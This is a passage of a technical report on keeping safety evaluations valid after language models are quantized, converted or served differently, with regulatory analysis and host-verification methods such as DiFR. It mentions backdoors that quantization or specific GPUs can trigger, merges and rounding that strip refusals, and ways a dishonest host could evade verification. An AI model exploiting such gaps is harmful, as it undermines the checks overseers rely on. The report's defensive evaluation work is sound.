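For example, one of their models estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error was 0.053 and the limit was 0.07, which leaves a margin of 0.017. If the inference model never differs from the trained one by more than 0.017, its average error cannot exceed 0.07. The group repeated this calculation for eight measures of error and used the smallest margin, 0.008.

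Because the margin applies to each input separately, changes cannot cancel out as they can in an average score.

Valot and colleagues applied the method to the weight estimator and to a model that estimates the loads on an aircraft. The table shows the largest difference from the trained model in each number format, and whether they counted it as a pass.

| Number format | Weight estimator (margin 0.008) | Load estimator (margin 0.015) |
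|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit floating point, FP16 | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 16-bit floating point, BF16 | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

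FP16 passed and BF16 failed, although both use 16 bits, because BF16 uses fewer of them for a number's digits. Two of the load estimator's failures are puzzling, since a difference of 0.01 is within the 0.015 margin. The group did not test fewer than 10 bits, but the trend suggests that a 4-bit version of either model would fail badly.

A model within the margin is guaranteed to meet the accuracy requirements, but one that fails the test may also meet them, and the company could check by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. The group measured the differences on 4,288 test inputs for one model and 2,000 for the other, so a model could pass despite having a planted behavior that none of those inputs triggers. Valot and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may not be enough, and suggest that future work could prove that the margin holds or bound the probability of exceeding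 it.

The method would be hard to apply to a chatbot. It needs a correct answer for each input and a measure of how far the model's output is from that answer, but a request to a chatbot can have many good replies.

### Aviation rules still in draft

None of this is settled regulation. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, has worked on artificial intelligence since 2019. EUROCAE opened a draft standard, ED-324, for comment in August 2025. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026.

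EASA is moving from guidance to regulation. It published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet responded to the comments as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds more kinds of AI and more autonomous systems.

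Even the final versions may leave many questions unanswered. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that regulators have not yet said which tools and methods a company should use to meet EASA's objectives. The margin test is therefore one proposal that EASA might not accept. Valot and colleagues add that neither the concept paper nor the draft standard covers the systems whose failure would be most dangerous.

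### Medical changes planned in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device get approval for future changes. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application for the device. If the FDA authorizes both, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application for each. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, give the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their impact.

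Suppose that a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The FDA authorized it at 16 bits, but the company expects to round the model to 4 bits so that it can run on portable scanners. A plan for this change might contain the following:

- **Description of the change.** The company will round the weights to 4 bits with a named method and leave everything else as it is.
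- **Testing protocol.** The company will run the rounded model on 2,000 new X-rays from several hospitals. It will release the model only if it finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs and raises no more false alarms than before.
- **Impact assessment.** Patients could be scanned at the bedside, but rounding might make the model miss small collapses, so the company will report results for these separately.

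The company can release the rounded model without asking the FDA again if it passes, but the plan does not cover a model that fails or one that uses 3 bits instead. The guidance also sets out which changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

A plan sets the criteria for success before anyone sees the results. That would have helped with the 16 claims about compressed language models that Singh audited, none of which had a margin set in advance. But a plan can still omit an important test. If the company in the example left separate results for small collapses out of its plan, the rounded model could miss more of them and still find 95% of all collapses.

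The FDA also limits how far a device can drift through planned changes. Makers often get a device cleared by showing that it is similar to one already on the market. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that a device changed under a plan can be used for this comparison once the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application. A maker therefore cannot use each new version made under its plan as the accepted baseline for the next.

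The volunteer who rounds a general-purpose model has no medical product and so no plan. If the company builds the 4-bit file into a new device, it has to show the FDA that the device works with that file, regardless of what the original developer tested. If the company already has authorization for a 16-bit version, it can switch without a new application only if its plan covers the switch and the file passes the planned tests. A hospital that installed the volunteer's file on its own initiative could not rely on the company's plan, and under US device rules it might count as a remanufacturer, meaning someone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety.

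### Foreseen changes under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before selling such a system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act as adopted in 2024 defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose can also count.

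Article 43 applies this to systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial modifications. The definition is not limited to such systems, so a provider could probably plan a 4-bit version in the same way. Unlike the FDA, EU authorities often would not review the plan beforehand, because the Act lets providers of many high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves.

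Some details may have changed since 2024. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act and to EU aviation law in November 2025. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved simplified AI rules in June 2026.

Suppose the company in the 4-bit case sells a tool for screening job applicants. If it builds the tool around the volunteer's file from the start, it is the provider and has to assess the tool with that file. If an employer buys a 16-bit version and replaces the model with the 4-bit file, the employer may become the provider and need a new assessment, depending on whether the rounding affects compliance. The employer can find that out only by testing. The Act does not specify how large a change in accuracy or bias would count, or which tests would be enough, and leaves further detail to Commission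 guidelines.

### A lighter test for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show they comply. Developers who follow its safety chapter agree to assess dangers such as help with biological weapons, and to report the results to the EU's AI Office.

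Appendix 2 of the code lets a developer do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. For example, the developer need not have outsiders evaluate the new model. To qualify for a given risk, the model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the model to cause harm.
- The model scores no higher than the earlier one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences.
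- The developer knows of no differences, for instance in abilities or safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk.

Lightweight benchmarks could easily miss the loss of refusals that Kadadekar found in some compressed models. Suppose that rounding to 4 bits lowers a model's score on questions about dangerous biology from 70% to 68%, and its refusal rate from 95% to 60%. The lower score makes the model look slightly safer, although it has become much more likely to help with an attack.

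The other two conditions might catch the problem. Weaker refusals are a difference in safeguards, but a developer who has not tested refusals may not know that they have weakened. Published cases of lost refusals make such a loss foreseeable, so a careful developer would test for it, but the code does not specifically require a refusal test after quantization.

Appendix 3.2 asks developers to evaluate a model in a way that matches its expected use. Its examples are the tools the model can call and the software built around it, not number formats or chips. A developer that serves its model at 4 bits could hardly claim that a 16-bit test matches the expected use. The case for requiring the developer to test a converted version is weaker when an unrelated party makes it later, even if most users end up running that version.

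Measure 7.6 requires a developer to update its safety report when it has reason to believe that its original safety argument no longer holds. One example is a material change in the model's abilities or tendencies through further training, new tools or more computing power during use. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Serious incidents can also trigger an update, so a developer might have to update its report on learning that a popular 4-bit copy had stopped refusing harmful requests. The measure does not require the developer to look for such copies.

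### When a volunteer becomes a provider

The code covers the developer's duties but leaves open whether the volunteer has any. The Commission answered this in its July 2025 guidelines, which set out when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The main criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out how much computing power the original took, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 operations for models presumed to have systemic risk.

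Quantization comes nowhere near this. Suppose that training the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, so that the limit is 10^25. Running 262,000 tokens of calibration data through a model the size of GLM-5.2 takes at most about

2 × 743 billion × 262,000 ≈ 4 × 10^17 operations,

which is one 25-millionth of the limit. Plain rounding takes far less. Pruning, merging and most fine-tuning would also stay well below it.

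The criterion spares volunteers and small companies from obligations they could not meet. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behavior. Rounding takes about the same amount of computing power whether it removes most of a model's refusals or none of them, and a merge that disables refusals involves no training.

If the company in the 4-bit case sells an ordinary chatbot, the volunteer is therefore not a provider under the guidelines, and the company does not become one by running the file. The chatbot is probably not a high-risk system, so it would not need a conformity assessment. The original developer has to assess its own model, but neither the code nor the guidelines explicitly require it to test a 4-bit copy made by someone else. The company might still test the file to protect its customers or its reputation, but these rules would not require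 it to check whether the chatbot still refuses harmful requests.

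## Writing down what an evaluation covers

The EU's rules would not require anyone to test the 4-bit file behind an ordinary chatbot, so a company that runs such a file has to decide for itself whether the developer's safety test still applies. It can decide only if the evaluator has written down which configurations the result covers. In the notation used earlier, the evaluator observes *f*(*w*, *e*), the behavior of weights *w* in environment *e*. In a coverage statement, the evaluator names a set of weights and environments and claims that the result holds for all of them.

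### Four ways to state coverage

The narrowest statement covers one file, run with one set of software and settings on one type of chip. This suits a company that tests the same system it is about to sell, because nobody has to infer anything about an untested version. It helps few other people, because a statement about one quantized version of GLM-5.2 would leave out the other 140 on Hugging Face and would stop applying once the host updated its software.

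A named list gives several configurations that the evaluator has tested. It works well for a developer that publishes three file formats and serves them on two types of GPU, since six tests cover everything it offers. Readers may wrongly assume that unlisted configurations are safe too, for instance that a list with 4-bit and 8-bit versions also covers a 6-bit version. An attacker who knows the list can target a configuration that is not on it.

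A third option is to cover a family defined by a method and a range, such as "GPTQ at 4 to 8 bits". Users who quantize the model themselves can then rely on the result even if their own file isn't listed. But the evaluator tests only some members of the family and infers the results for the rest. That inference can fail, as Giacobbe and colleagues found when they varied the number of bits, so the statement should name the members that the evaluator tested.

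The broadest statement covers every set of weights within a certain distance of the released checkpoint. It could apply to compression methods not yet invented, and anyone converting the model could check whether a new file qualifies by subtracting one set of weights from the other. But current proofs cover distances far too small to include the changes made by rounding a large language model's weights, and tests with random noise support a much weaker claim. The statement also leaves out changes of software and hardware, and distilled students, whose weights have no fixed relation to the teacher's.

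Evaluators also have to decide what they are testing. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, argue that an AI agent's score has no clear meaning until the evaluator declares which parts belong to the tested system and which outside conditions stay fixed or vary. The same applies to refusals. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, for example, can block a request under its own content policy. An evaluator who counts that as a refusal has tested the service, so the result does not cover the same model weights without the service's filter.

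### What identifies a configuration

The label "INT4" specifies little more than the number of bits per weight. In the book *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) compared a 4-bit AWQ version of Qwen3-14B with the 16-bit original. The two scored within a point of each other on general knowledge and mathematics, but the AWQ version solved five fewer of 164 programming problems. An AWQ version of Mistral 7B scored higher than its original on all three tests. The five-problem difference could be chance, and Verma concludes only that approval should apply to the exact file and tasks tested. Verma's notes do not record the calibration data or the exact revision of the Qwen file, so the comparison would be hard to repeat.

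A label such as "4-bit" leaves out details such as group size, the number of weights that share one scale. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, while storing one for every 128 adds an eighth of a bit. Two "4-bit" files can therefore use 4.5 and 4.125 bits per weight. An outlying weight coarsens the rounding of 31 other weights in the first file and 127 in the second.

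The table lists what an evaluator should record.

| Field | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Hash of the weights and of the files that split text into tokens | Different files can share a name |
| Quantization method | Method, tool and version | Five codebases gave different weights for one model and format |
| Bits and group size | Values for weights, activations and cache | Rounding only the cache can remove most refusals |
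| Calibration data | Dataset and exact sample | It can decide whether a planted behavior appears |
| Excluded layers | Layers left at higher precision | Two 4-bit versions of GLM-5.2 round different layers |
| Kernels | Routines for attention and matrix multiplication, and any compiler | Changing only the attention routine altered 39 to 55% of outputs in Verma's tests |
| Serving program | Name, version and settings | Defaults differ between programs |
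| Hardware | Type and number of chips, and how they share the model | One backdoor worked on an A100 but not on an H200 |
| Batching | Largest batch, and whether kernels are batch-invariant | A bug at Anthropic appeared only with certain batch sizes |
| Generation | Prompt template, temperature and length limit | A limit of 8 tokens instead of 1,024 cut Qwen3-8B's mathematics score from 93.18% to 0.08% |

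The serving program can affect a model's score more than many evaluators assume. In one comparison, *The Silent Hyperparameter* kept the weights, 16-bit format, GPU, batch size and temperature fixed. A 7-billion-weight DeepSeek model solved 78.5% of school mathematics problems with Hugging Face's Transformers library, 78.2% with llama.cpp and 61.9% with Ollama. The model's answers with Transformers and Ollama differed on 27% of the problems. Both llama.cpp and Ollama loaded 16-bit GGUF files, so Ollama's default settings are a more likely cause of its lower score than the weights. In the same study's survey of about 35,000 machine learning papers, the papers rarely named the serving software.

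Names can mislead evaluators too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, reports that some of the models under test were also used to prepare or judge the attacks. The organizers noticed this overlap only after running the tests. In the next version, they plan to compare checkpoints instead of the names that services give them.

### Choosing among 1,600 combinations

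Suppose that an evaluator wants to cover five quantizers, four bit widths, four calibration sets, four group sizes and five GPUs. The number of combinations is

5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 1,600.

Some of these combinations are redundant because plain rounding uses no calibration data, but testing each one with three serving programs and four batch sizes would multiply the total by 12.

Pairwise testing reduces the work by requiring only that every pair of choices, such as GPTQ with an H100, appears together in at least one test. This takes at least 25 tests, because there are 25 pairs of a quantizer and a GPU and each test can include only one of them. In this case 25 tests are also enough. Number the quantizers *i* and the GPUs *j* from 0 to 4, test every pair, and choose the other settings by

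bit width = *i* + *j*, calibration set = *i* + 2*j*, group size = *i* + 3*j*,

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. These three settings have just four options, numbered 0 to 3, so the evaluator can pick any option when the result is 4.

The 25 tests can miss a behavior that appears only when three particular choices are combined. They cover at most 250 of the 844 possible triples. For instance, only five tests use GPTQ, so they cover at most five of its 16 combinations of bit width and calibration set. The advertising behavior that Zhan and colleagues planted depended on such a combination. Covering every triple would take at least 100 tests.

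The table compares pairwise testing with three other ways to choose 25 configurations, assuming that the model passes every test.

| Selection | What 25 passes support | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | With 95% confidence, at most 11% of all combinations would fail | A rare failing combination that many people use |
| Pairwise | No single choice or pair of choices always causes a failure | Failures that need three or more choices |
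| Popularity-weighted | With 95% confidence, at most 11% of use is on failing configurations | Attacks aimed at less common configurations |
| Adversarial | The worst configurations the evaluator could find still pass | Whatever the search overlooked |

If a particular quantizer fails on a particular GPU, pairwise testing always includes that pair, while 25 random tests have a 64% chance of including it. The advantage nearly disappears for combinations of three settings. Random tests have a 27% chance of including a given combination of quantizer, bit width and calibration set, and pairwise tests include at most 31% of these combinations.

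In *Pimp My LLM*, Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy (2026) tried both random and pairwise sampling on the text-generation settings in the Transformers library, which allow about 9.37 trillion valid configurations. Two pairwise methods covered every pair with just 77 and 81 configurations, and the researchers added 96 random ones. They ran all 254 on three small programming models and used the results to predict the accuracy of untested configurations. The random and pairwise samples led to almost equally good predictions. This is encouraging for average accuracy, but they kept the weights at 16 bits and did not measure refusals, and a good prediction of the average can still miss a rare failure.

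An evaluator who weights the selection of test settings by popularity needs to know which settings people use. *How Developers Configure LLM Inference* (Zine, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,398 public programming projects that run models through Transformers, vLLM or OpenAI's interface. Of the documented options, 78.9% appeared in at most a tenth of the projects that used the corresponding software. Between 57 and 62% of the combinations of two or more options occurred in only one project. An evaluator can therefore cover the popular options fairly easily, but not the combinations. The study counted only options that developers had set explicitly in Python code, and it did not weight projects by their number of users.

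Adversarial selection looks for the worst case. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tries different settings of each attack on a set of development prompts, keeps the most successful ones, and measures the final results on other prompts. An evaluator could search for weak model configurations in the same way, with a short refusal test on many configurations and a full test on the worst. The full test should use separate prompts because a configuration can look worse than it is by chance. If 100 configurations all have a true failure rate of 2% and each answers 100 prompts, the worst one will probably fail at least six times.

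A sensible way to divide 40 tests might be 25 for pairwise coverage, ten for the most popular configurations and five for the worst ones found so far. The evaluator should report the three groups separately, because an average that includes deliberately chosen bad cases does not estimate what users experience.

### What counts as a pass

The simplest criterion is an average score. MLPerf, a benchmark of how fast computer systems run AI models, lets companies lower the precision if accuracy stays high enough. For gpt-oss-120B, MLCommons (2026) requires 82.92% on a mathematics competition, 74.95% on graduate-level science questions and 84.68% on programming problems. For DeepSeek-R1, it requires 99% of the score of an 8-bit reference version. Principled Technologies' *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (2026) describes a stricter tier of 99.9% for some models. AIwire (2025) reported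 that even 4-bit systems have met the accuracy targets.

These thresholds stop companies from gaining speed by making the answers much worse. But an average can hide changed answers, so Verma recommends also reporting how many changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Small losses can also accumulate. If the developer, the converter and the host each keep 99% of the previous version's score, about 97% of the original score remains, so all three should compare their versions with the same original model.

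MLPerf also includes a check that the accuracy and speed results come from the same system. For gpt-oss-120B, companies measure speed on article summaries and accuracy on harder problems, so a company could use an accurate configuration for the accuracy test and a faster, less accurate one for the speed test. MLCommons therefore requires companies to repeat the accuracy test's science questions in the mode used to measure speed, and to keep the average length of the summaries within 10% of the reference. A safety evaluator could likewise send refusal tests through a host's normal servers during busy hours.

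Safety needs its own limits, because a better mathematics score does not make up for a lost refusal. An evaluator could set three:

- the highest acceptable rate of harmful answers;
- the largest share of the original model's refusals that may turn into compliance;
- the largest acceptable rise in refusals of harmless requests.

The second limit catches losses that new refusals would offset in an average. The third catches a model that looks safe because it refuses almost everything. A model should pass only if the upper confidence bound, not just the observed rate, is below the limit. Dangerous subjects also need separate results. If 50 of 2,000 test requests concern biological weapons and the model fails on ten of those 50 and no others, the overall failure rate is 0.5%, but the rate for biological weapons is 20%.

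### Tying the result to a file

An evaluation result is useful only if people can tell whether they have the model it describes. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single weight changes the code. An evaluator can put the hash, the configuration and the results into one document and sign it digitally. Anyone can then check that the document is genuine and that a downloaded file is the one tested. Verma also recommends recording hashes of the software package, prompts and answers, and rejecting any record that identifies a model by a changeable label such as "main".

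Two servers can load files with the same hash and still run different configurations, because a server can round the weights while loading the file, as one of Liu and Yan's servers did. A customer also cannot use the hash to check what a remote host is running, because the customer never sees the file.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by publishing the low-precision version they tested. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 for 4-bit weights, so its users have less reason to quantize the model themselves. This works only if the published file is small enough, and Z.ai's 8-bit GLM-5.2 is too large for most users.

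If the developer doesn't publish a small version, whoever converts the model can publish the full recipe. Others can then repeat the conversion and compare hashes, if the software gives the same result every time. A match confirms where the file came from, but a genuine conversion can still activate a dormant behavior.

### Checking a host from outside

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a way to check whether a host is running the model it advertises. Their main method, Token-DiFR, relies on the fact that a model's random choices are not really random. The software gives every possible token a score, adds noise that it generates from a starting number called a seed, and outputs the token with the highest total. Someone with the same weights and seed can repeat the calculation for each token of the host's reply and measure

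gap = total for the expected token − total for the host's token.

Suppose the verifier's totals are 5.3 for "big", 5.1 for "large" and 2.3 for "blue". The gap is 0 if the host's reply contains "big" and 0.2 if it contains "large", which a different order of additions could explain. If the reply contains "blue", the gap is 3, and something is probably wrong. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range that honest hosts produce. The check takes little compute because the verifier can process a finished reply in one pass, often three to five times as fast as writing it.

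In tests on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the host was honest. The method separated 4-bit weights from the 16-bit original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting an 8-bit cache usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second method, Activation-DiFR, needed two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but the host has to send compressed records of the model's internal values along with the replies.

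Token-DiFR requires the weights, so customers cannot use it on closed models such as Claude, although the companies that run those models can. The host must also accept the customer's seed and reveal how its software uses that seed. At temperature 0 the seed is unnecessary, but a dishonest host could serve the real model at that setting and a cheaper one at all others. Without a shared seed, the verifier can measure how probable the host's tokens are under the reference model. Detecting some faults this way takes about five to ten times as many tokens, and a host can defeat the check by adjusting the temperature.

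Differences between honest hosts can also hide small faults. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted several GPU setups as honest for the 30-billion-weight model, the standard version of the test could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0. One honest serving program differed from the reference about as much as an 8-bit cache did, so the verifier has to decide how much variation to allow. The group did not test speculative decoding, a common technique where a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

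DiFR measures whether a host follows the stated configuration. It doesn't test whether that configuration is safe, so a faithful host passes even if the reference model has lost its refusals. A backdoor that depends on the host's GPU could produce large differences from the reference, but only on prompts that activate it. Cryptographic proofs of the whole calculation would require less trust, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes per token for a 7-billion-weight model.

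### Who does the work, and what it costs

It makes sense to give each task to whoever has the necessary information, whatever the law requires of them.

| Party | Work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test every published file, including a low-precision one; publish the limits and the original model's result on each test request | Expert judgment of dangerous answers, repeated for each file |
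| Converter | Publish the source hash and full recipe; compare refusals with the original's | Computing time and review of changed answers |
| Host | Disclose the configuration; accept seeds; repeat tests after updates | Regular test traffic and some loss of flexibility |
| User | Match the configuration to the coverage statement; test the intended task; spot-check the host | Staff time and a few thousand tokens per check |

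Generating the answers is often the cheapest part of an evaluation. In tests on one H100 at an assumed $4 per hour, Verma estimated that a million output tokens cost $7.96 when the GPU handled one request at a time and about 6 cents with efficient batching. At those rates, a test with 1,200 requests and 500-token answers (600,000 tokens) would cost between 4 cents and $4.78. Running it on 25 configurations would cost between about $1 and $119. These figures leave out quantizing and loading the model. A model that needs eight GPUs would cost at least eight times as much per hour.

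Judging the answers takes far more effort. The 25 tests produce 30,000 answers, which would take one person 500 hours to read at a minute each. An automatic judge with human checks on 2% of the answers would reduce the reading to ten hours but would introduce errors, as the automatic scorer did in Kadadekar's batching experiment.

Volunteers who convert large models may be unable to run the original for comparison. The developer can help by publishing whether the original refused each test request, without publishing any harmful answers. The converter then only has to run the new version, and everyone who downloads the file can use the results of that one test.

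### A sample coverage statement

The model, hashes and results in the following example statement are all invented. In this example, a company uses "Heron 8B" to answer customers' questions at temperature 0 and has tested one 4-bit file on two types of GPU.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Form of coverage | A named list of two configurations, identical except for the GPU |
| Source | Heron 8B, 16-bit checkpoint, hash beginning 4c1e |
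| Tested file | Heron 8B GPTQ, hash beginning 9ab7, signed by the developer |
| Quantization | GPTQ; 4-bit weights; groups of 128; calibration on 512 listed samples from C4; output layer left at 16 bits |
| Software | vLLM 0.23.0 in a package with hash beginning e62d; standard kernels; 16-bit cache |
| Hardware and batching | One H100 or one A100; 1 to 64 requests at once |
| Generation | Developer's prompt template; temperature 0; up to 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output |
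| Capability | Original 70.0% on 5,000 exam questions; 69.7% on both GPUs; minimum 69.3% |
| Harmful answers | 48 (H100) and 49 (A100) in 2,000 randomly drawn requests; true rates below 3.3% on both GPUs with 95% joint confidence; limit 3.5% |
| Lost refusals | 14 (H100) and 16 (A100) of the original's 1,960; limit 2% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Original 31 in 1,000; 34 (H100) and 36 (A100); limit 50 |
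| Remote check | Token-DiFR on 5,000 tokens each week, through an ordinary customer account |
| Not covered | Any other file, including other 4-bit versions; further training, merging, pruning or distillation; other GPUs or software versions; an 8-bit cache; other temperatures; use with tools; languages other than English; behaviors that need a secret phrase |
| Repeat all tests if | The file or its quantization changes, or someone reports a serious failure that the tests missed |
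| Repeat capability and refusal tests if | The GPU, serving program, kernels, prompt template, cache format or largest batch changes |
| Expiry | May 31, 2027 |

This statement does not cover running the same file on an H200, even though the weights are identical. A host that wants to do that would have to repeat the 5,000 exam questions and 3,000 refusal requests on that GPU before the company could add a third configuration to the list. Rounding Heron to 4 bits with different calibration data produces a different file, which needs its own statement.
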